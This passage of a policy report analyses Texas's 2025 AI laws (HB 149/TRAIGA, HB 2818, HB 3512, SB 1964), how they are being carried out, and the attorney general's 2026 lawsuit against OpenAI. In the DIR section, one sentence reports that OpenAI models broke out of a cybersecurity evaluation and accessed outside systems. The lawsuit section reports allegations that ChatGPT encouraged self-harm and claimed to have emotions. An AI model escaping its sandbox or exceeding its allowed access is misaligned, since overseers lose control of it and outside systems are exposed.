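Every version of HB 149 required government agencies to tell consumers when they are interacting with AI, even if it is obvious. Private companies have no general duty to do this, so a bank, for example, need not tell customers under this law that its chatbot is AI. The exception is health care, where the filed version and the House substitute merely allowed providers to put the notice in patient forms. The Senate required providers to give it to the patient or the patient's representative by the date of the first service or treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

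These details match Cox's requests for the Texas e-Health Alliance quite closely. She got only part of what she wanted on the definition of "government". Schwertner's amendment defined a "governmental entity" to exclude universities and hospital districts, which run many of the state's public hospitals. Cities and counties remained covered, although Cox had proposed leaving out local governments. The bans on social scoring and biometric identification apply to a "governmental entity", but the duty to disclose applies to a "governmental agency", which the law doesn't define. A university therefore could not be sure from the text whether its admissions chatbot must identify itself. A hospital district treating patients has less room for doubt, because the separate duty on health care providers applies to it.

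The law also made state agencies' use of AI part of their routine oversight. DIR must collect an evaluation of each agency's use of AI, and the Sunset Advisory Commission must consider that use in its reviews.

### Enforcement

The filed version gave the attorney general authority to enforce the bill but did not say whether anyone else could sue. The House substitute made that authority exclusive and expressly ruled out private lawsuits. TCJL's *AI Regulatory Legislation Clears House Committee* welcomed this change and the added protections for defendants. The change went directly against what Welch of EFF-Austin wanted.

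An investigation under the law starts with a complaint through the attorney general's website. The attorney general can then demand information about the system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, performance, limitations and safeguards. The filed version required only "high-level" descriptions of several of these items. The House substitute removed that limit, and the Senate restored it. The law gave the attorney general until September 1, 2026, to set up the website, eight months after the bans took effect.

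If the attorney general finds a violation, the company has 60 days after written notice to fix it, document the fix and make any necessary changes to its policies. HB 1709 had allowed 30 days. The filed version and the House substitute also required the company to tell the new council and, where possible, the consumer that it had fixed the problem. The Senate removed this requirement, so a person who files a complaint may never hear from the company about the result.

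The Texas Legislature's enrolled text sets the following penalties:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have fixed but did not, or for breaking its written statement that it had fixed one;
- $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that a court finds impossible to fix;
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

The penalty amounts did not change after filing. For violations that companies could fix, they were far below HB 1709's fines of $50,000 to $100,000. The filed version let the attorney general assess penalties as administrative fines, but the House substitute required a lawsuit and court findings. State agencies can also fine people they license up to $100,000 or revoke their licenses, but only after a finding of violation and a recommendation from the attorney general.

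The House substitute gave defendants more protection. They can't be held liable if someone else uses their system in a prohibited way, which addresses NetChoice's concern about chatbot developers and their users. They are also not liable if they discover a violation through outside feedback, testing, state guidelines or an internal review. An internal review counts only if the company substantially follows a recognized framework for managing AI risk, such as the generative AI framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. Following the NIST framework is therefore not a complete defense by itself, although TCJL's summary listed it as one.

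The filed version protected a company that "discovers and cures" a violation, but the later versions mention only discovery. Under a literal reading, a company could test its system, find a violation, leave it in place and still escape liability. A court might well resist that reading, since it would leave the 60-day deadline with little purpose.

The law also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care. Reasonable care was the central duty in HB 1709, but the final law's bans do not require it. The presumption looks like a leftover from the earlier bill.

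TCJL still thought the bill exposed Texas businesses to too much risk. It preferred detailed rules and ordinary administrative proceedings to "one-off lawsuits". It also warned that a Texas company could face penalties for using a foreign developer's system while the developer remained beyond the reach of Texas courts. This is less likely for discrimination, because the state must prove intent, and a company that unknowingly bought a biased system would not have broken the law. The final law omits HB 1709's exemption for small businesses and has no exemption for non-commercial open-source developers, though Texas Policy Research had asked for relief for both.

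### Local rules, the sandbox and the council

The ban on local AI regulation did not change in any version of the bill. It overrides any ordinance, resolution or rule that a local government adopts "regarding the use of artificial intelligence systems". This wording is broad enough that it might override a city's rules on how its own police department uses AI.

The Texas Tribune traced the sandbox, the only disputed feature with a documented origin, to a recommendation by the 2024 select committee on AI. Under the filed version, companies would have applied to the council. The House substitute gave the decision to DIR, protected participants from punishment under laws that the program waived, and made clear that the program could not waive HB 149's own bans. The Senate also required approval from any agency that would normally regulate the company, so a firm testing a medical product might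 need permission from both DIR and a health regulator. DIR can extend a test beyond 36 months if it finds good cause. Quarterly reports stayed in the bill despite Cox's doubts.

The Senate made the council smaller and weaker. The House had kept the filed version's ten members, including two nonvoting legislators. The Senate cut the council to seven members of the public, three appointed by the governor, two by the lieutenant governor and two by the speaker. It also reduced the council's power to "investigate and evaluate" undue influence by technology companies to a power only to evaluate it. Instead of monitoring the sandbox, the council would receive DIR's reports on it. This mostly went against Baddour's wish for the council to be able to examine participants. But the council can now recommend removing a participant based on its own findings, where the House version had required a finding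 by a regulatory agency.

No version of HB 149 let the council make binding rules, whereas HB 1709 would have let its council adopt standards for ethical AI development. The House substitute removed a cap that would have limited the council's costs to 4% of DIR's budget. Texas Policy Research had also asked for a review of the council by 2030, but the final law doesn't require one.

The Senate added a condition on the floor that could matter more than the council's size. A state agency does not have to carry out a duty under the law in any year when the legislature has not specifically funded it. The agency must instead report this in its next budget request and estimate the cost. The condition covers DIR's duty to create the sandbox and the attorney general's duty to build the complaint website, and it seems to cover state agencies' duty to tell people they are talking to an AI system.

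## The committee's other AI bills and how the laws have been carried out

Besides HB 149, which covered both companies and government, the committee approved three bills about government's own use of AI, and all three became law. HB 2818 created an AI division within DIR, HB 3512 required AI training for public employees, and SB 1964 set rules for AI in state and local government. Capriglione wrote the two House bills. Tan Parker, the Republican senator who had co-chaired the earlier AI council with him, wrote SB 1964.

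The dates below come from LegiPlex's *Texas House Bill HB2818*, *Texas House Bill HB3512* and *Texas Senate Bill SB1964*, except the date the House committee approved SB 1964, which comes from FastDemocracy. The Senate committee's votes are in the Texas Legislature's *Committee Substitute for H.B. No. 2818* (2025) and the matching texts for HB 3512 and SB 1964.

| Step (2025) | HB 2818 | HB 3512 | SB 1964 |
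|---|---|---|---|
| House committee hearing | March 26 | April 2 | May 7 |
| House committee approval | April 1 | April 17 | May 16 |
| House vote | April 25 | May 6 | May 28 |
| Senate committee approval | May 23 (11–0) | May 22 (11–0) | April 22 (11–0) |
| Senate vote | May 26 | May 25 | April 28 |
| Governor's action | June 20 | June 20 | June 20 |

### AI in state and local government

HB 2818 was meant to help agencies use generative AI, especially to modernize or replace outdated computer systems. DIR can build the AI tools itself, buy them or hire a vendor. According to Texas Policy Research's *HB 2818*, the filed bill required AI to do at least 90% of the work under a vendor's contract, and a substitute lowered this to a majority. Even a majority could be hard to measure, because an AI model might write most of the code for a new benefits system while the vendor's staff spent far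 longer testing it.

The new division must report how much time and money each finished project saved. It would cost about $8.1 million through August 2027, including nine employees. Texas Policy Research recommended a "no" vote unless lawmakers added an end date, performance targets and limits on spending and staff. That objection has some merit, because the division reports on its own projects and its staff have an incentive to overstate the savings. But nobody opposed the bill at its House hearing, and the policy group Texas 2036 registered in favor, according to the Texas House.

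HB 3512 added AI to the yearly cybersecurity training that many public employees already had to take. According to Texas Policy Research's *HB 3512*, the requirement covers state and local officials and staff, including those in school districts, if they use a computer for at least a quarter of their duties. DIR must certify at least five training programs a year.

The committee heard HB 3512 on April 2, the day it approved HB 149. At the end of that meeting, it took testimony on "Government Use and Regulation of AI and Emerging Technology", according to its minutes. This was one of four general subjects, along with cybersecurity, a program to reduce emissions and the state's Office of Public Interest Counsel. The minutes don't summarize the testimony.

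SB 1964 was the most far-reaching of the three. Its sponsor told the committee that existing law did not do enough to address transparency, accountability and individual rights when government uses AI, according to the Texas House. The bill called for a code of ethics, an advisory board and a sandbox where agencies could test AI systems. It also set stricter requirements for "heightened scrutiny" systems, which agencies must assess.

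This category applies to government some of the requirements that Capriglione had dropped for companies. DIR's public notice for such systems covers AI that plays a controlling role in consequential decisions, much as HB 1709 covered AI that was a substantial factor in them. A state agency that lets AI decide who qualifies for a benefit therefore has duties that a landlord using AI to reject tenants does not.

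Parker said that AI should "support, not replace, human judgment" in critical decisions, according to Capitol Releases. How strongly the law enforces this is less clear. The Texas Legislature's analysis of the final bill mentions a complaint webpage, voided contracts and referrals to the state comptroller. But Texas Policy Research's *SB 1964* found that a committee substitute scaled back the filed bill's enforcement and transparency rules, so the analysis may make the law sound stronger than it is.

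The bill drew little controversy at its House hearing. According to the Texas House, Greyson Gee of the Texas Public Policy Foundation and Steve Kinard of the AI Innovation Association testified for it, Soto of TechNet testified "on" it, and the City of Austin registered in favor. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) put the cost of the House committee's version at about $7.3 million through August 2027.

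### Bills that did not pass

Several other AI bills died after the speaker referred them to the committee. Besides HB 1709, BillTrack50 lists:

- SB 668, on disclosing information about AI;
- HB 3755, on the use of biometric identifiers in AI;
- HB 3808, which would have created an AI advisory council and a "learning laboratory";
- HB 4437, which would have had DIR build a system to authenticate and track certain digital content;
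- HB 5496, on the disclosure and use of AI.

SB 668 got furthest, clearing a Senate committee on April 9 and reaching the House committee on April 28, but LegiPlex's *House Delivery of Government Efficiency Committee Bills & Legislation* shows no House vote. HB 3808 failed as a separate bill, but HB 149 created its own council and testing program. Three bills on self-driving vehicles also died.

SB 2373, another AI-related bill from the committee's list, became law. It created a criminal offense and a civil penalty for financial exploitation that uses artificially generated media or phishing messages.

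### DIR's rules, training and sandbox

DIR has done most of the visible work since 2025. The agency released a draft code of ethics in November 2025, according to Educate Texas' *Texas Artificial Intelligence Policy Landscape* (2025), and its board adopted the final rules in February 2026. The rules set minimum standards for agencies that buy, build or use AI, including heightened scrutiny systems. DIR expected state agencies to adopt their own ethics policies by August, according to GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*.

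DIR certified AI training programs quickly. By early May, it had received 87 applications from training providers, certified 57 programs and rejected 21 for not meeting its standard. By August it had certified more than 100, at least 20 times the legal minimum, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. DIR also put a free course on YouTube in April, and it had more than 60,000 views by August. Views are a poor measure of how many employees completed the course, and neither the views nor the number of certified programs shows whether employees now use AI more carefully.

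DIR also published a standard notice called AI System Facts, which agencies and local governments can post wherever the public encounters their AI systems. Tony Sauerhoff, DIR's executive director, told its board that the notice satisfies both HB 149 and SB 1964. The notice gives a city or agency a simple way to comply, but it doesn't settle which bodies HB 149's disclosure duty covers. Agencies don't have to send completed notices to DIR, so DIR won't routinely see whether the notices are accurate.

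DIR also gathers information through its regular review of agencies' technology. For 2026 it added questions on which applications use AI, whether any need heightened scrutiny, and what agencies do to reduce the risks. Every agency took part, and DIR expected to finish a report in the fall. The answers are self-reported, but they could give legislators much more information about the government's use of AI than the notices do.

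The government sandbox has made slower progress. DIR first tested it internally and by August had begun working with six state agencies, and several others were interested. Sauerhoff said all six projects were in their early stages. The AI division that HB 2818 created was also still building its operations.

Board members asked Sauerhoff whether AI systems had breached state data centers or agency information. He said DIR knew of no such breach and could delete a test environment and its data after testing. The question was timely because OpenAI models had recently broken out of a cybersecurity evaluation and accessed outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

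### Two advisory bodies

SB 1964's advisory board had members well before HB 149's council did. The Office of the Texas Governor announced eight appointments to the board on November 6, 2025, with terms until September 2027 (*Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board*, 2025). Six appointees worked for state agencies, including the chief information officers of the attorney general's office and the health and transportation agencies. The other two worked for the technology companies CGI and Snowflake.

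Appointments to the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council were still pending in August 2026, more than seven months after HB 149 took effect, Sauerhoff told DIR's board. The delay matters mostly for private-sector AI, because the council, unlike the government board, helps oversee the sandbox for companies.

### Federal preemption

When Abbott signed HB 149 in June 2025, Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws, and his signing message addressed that possibility. The US Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1.

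In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order requiring the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for proposing to Congress a national standard that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so HB 149 would remain in force unless Congress overrode it or a court blocked it.

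The four Texas laws face different levels of risk. Trump's order said the proposal to Congress should exempt state laws on child safety and on a state's own purchase and use of AI. HB 2818, HB 3512 and SB 1964 deal almost entirely with government use. HB 149's rules for private developers are more exposed, though its bans on child sexual abuse material and on sexual chatbots that imitate children would probably fall within the child safety exception.

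### Legislative oversight in 2026

Between sessions, the speaker and the lieutenant governor give committees interim charges, which are subjects to study or programs to monitor. The Texas House of Representatives' *Interim Committee Charges* (2026) told Capriglione's committee in March to monitor all the legislation it had passed that became law, including HB 149 and the other AI laws. The charge named three laws as priorities, none of them AI laws. They dealt with the new Texas Cyber Command, a data system on early childhood, and how agencies make rules.

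The House also asked the committee to study how the state could use technology, including AI, to detect fraud and waste, and whether the state's data privacy law adequately protected Texans. AI appeared in the charges mainly as a tool for government.

The Senate gave HB 149 more attention. The Texas Lieutenant Governor's *2026 Interim Legislative Charges* (2026) directed the Committee on Business and Commerce to monitor HB 149 and SB 1964 by name and to recommend any legislation needed to improve them. The list also included a law on automated systems in health insurance claims. The Senate was therefore assigned the strongest formal review of HB 149 before the 2027 session, although the bill began in the House.

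Capriglione's committee scheduled a hearing on its charges for August 19, 2026. The Texas House of Representatives' *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026) listed only the three laws named in the monitoring charge and left out the phrase about all the committee's legislation, which made the charge look narrower than it was. The public could comment online on each of the three laws. HB 149 had no separate topic, but people could still raise it under oversight of DIR, which was also on the agenda.

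### Enforcement and the OpenAI lawsuit

Only the attorney general can sue under HB 149, and the office had until September 1, 2026, to open its complaint website. Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general, already had other ways to pursue technology companies. In September 2024 he settled with a health care AI company over allegedly false claims about its products, and in December he opened investigations into 15 technology and AI companies over the safety and privacy of minors, according to Crowell's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations*.

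On October 23, 2026, Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Collin County. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) describes a petition with two counts, neither under TRAIGA. One alleges violations of the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's main consumer protection law, and the other is brought under the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act.

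Under the DTPA, Texas alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while failing to warn people of its dangers. The state also says the product promotes self-harm and falsely presents itself as having human emotions. Under the SCOPE Act, it alleges that the free version has no age verification and that OpenAI doesn't give parents the controls the law requires. The petition also cites a Texas teenager who died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him it was safe to combine two drugs.

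Some of these claims overlap with TRAIGA, which bans developing AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. But a TRAIGA claim would have been harder to bring, because Texas would have had to prove that OpenAI intended the harm, rather than that it released a dangerous product and misled people about it. The office would also have had to give OpenAI 60 days to fix the problem, and the teenager died before TRAIGA took effect.

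The DTPA's breadth had already made it attractive to Paxton's office. Bracewell and Syed argued in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) that the state had stretched an already broad law to increase the legal risk for technology companies. The DTPA's penalties of up to $10,000 per violation are well below TRAIGA's maximum of $200,000, but they could add up quickly for a product with many users. The House committee had dropped HB 149's own ban on deceptive trade practices, but the DTPA has still proved useful against an AI company.

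In Paxton's lawsuit, Texas is also asking for much more than TRAIGA requires. It wants the court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas and to block any new model there until a court-approved outside evaluator has reviewed its safeguards. Even HB 1709 would not have required an outside evaluator to approve a model before its release. If the court agreed, OpenAI would face a stricter rule than any the committee considered for the whole industry. OpenAI did not immediately respond to The Texas Tribune's request for comment.

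Paxton's choice of target also drew attention because he was running for the US Senate with heavy support from Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, noted that Texas had taken no action against Musk over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, while California's attorney general had opened an investigation. This doesn't show that Paxton sued OpenAI to help Musk, and in the previous year he had also sued or settled with Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox. The lack of action over Grok does make Welch's objection to HB 149 more concrete, since people who think the attorney general has ignored a violation can't sue under the law themselves.

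TRAIGA might not apply to Grok's deepfakes anyway. Its ban on tools for making unlawful sexual images covers systems built solely for that purpose, and Grok is a general-purpose chatbot.

### The 2026 election

Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, will succeed Paxton as attorney general. He defeated the Republican Mayes Middleton on November 3, 2026, and will be the first Democrat to lead the office in almost 30 years (Klibanoff, 2026, *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general’s office in big upset*). Johnson will take over the OpenAI case and the sole power to sue under TRAIGA.

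Johnson and the other candidate were both senators when the Senate passed HB 149 by 31 votes to none, and both supported HB 2818 in committee, according to the Texas Legislature. A vote for HB 149 is little indication of how aggressively Johnson will enforce it. A new attorney general can change which companies the office investigates, but the requirement to prove intent and the 60-day period to cure violations will stay unless the legislature changes them.

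*Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance* (Klibanoff and Mahajan, 2026) reported that Republicans also lost the governorship and the lieutenant governorship. Those two offices appoint five of the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council's seven members. The Democratic successors can fill any of the five seats that Abbott and Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick leave empty.

Capriglione did not run for reelection to the House in 2026, so the committee will lose its chair even if the House keeps it. When the next regular session begins in January 2027, the House will adopt rules that could keep the committee, rename it or give its authority over AI to another committee.
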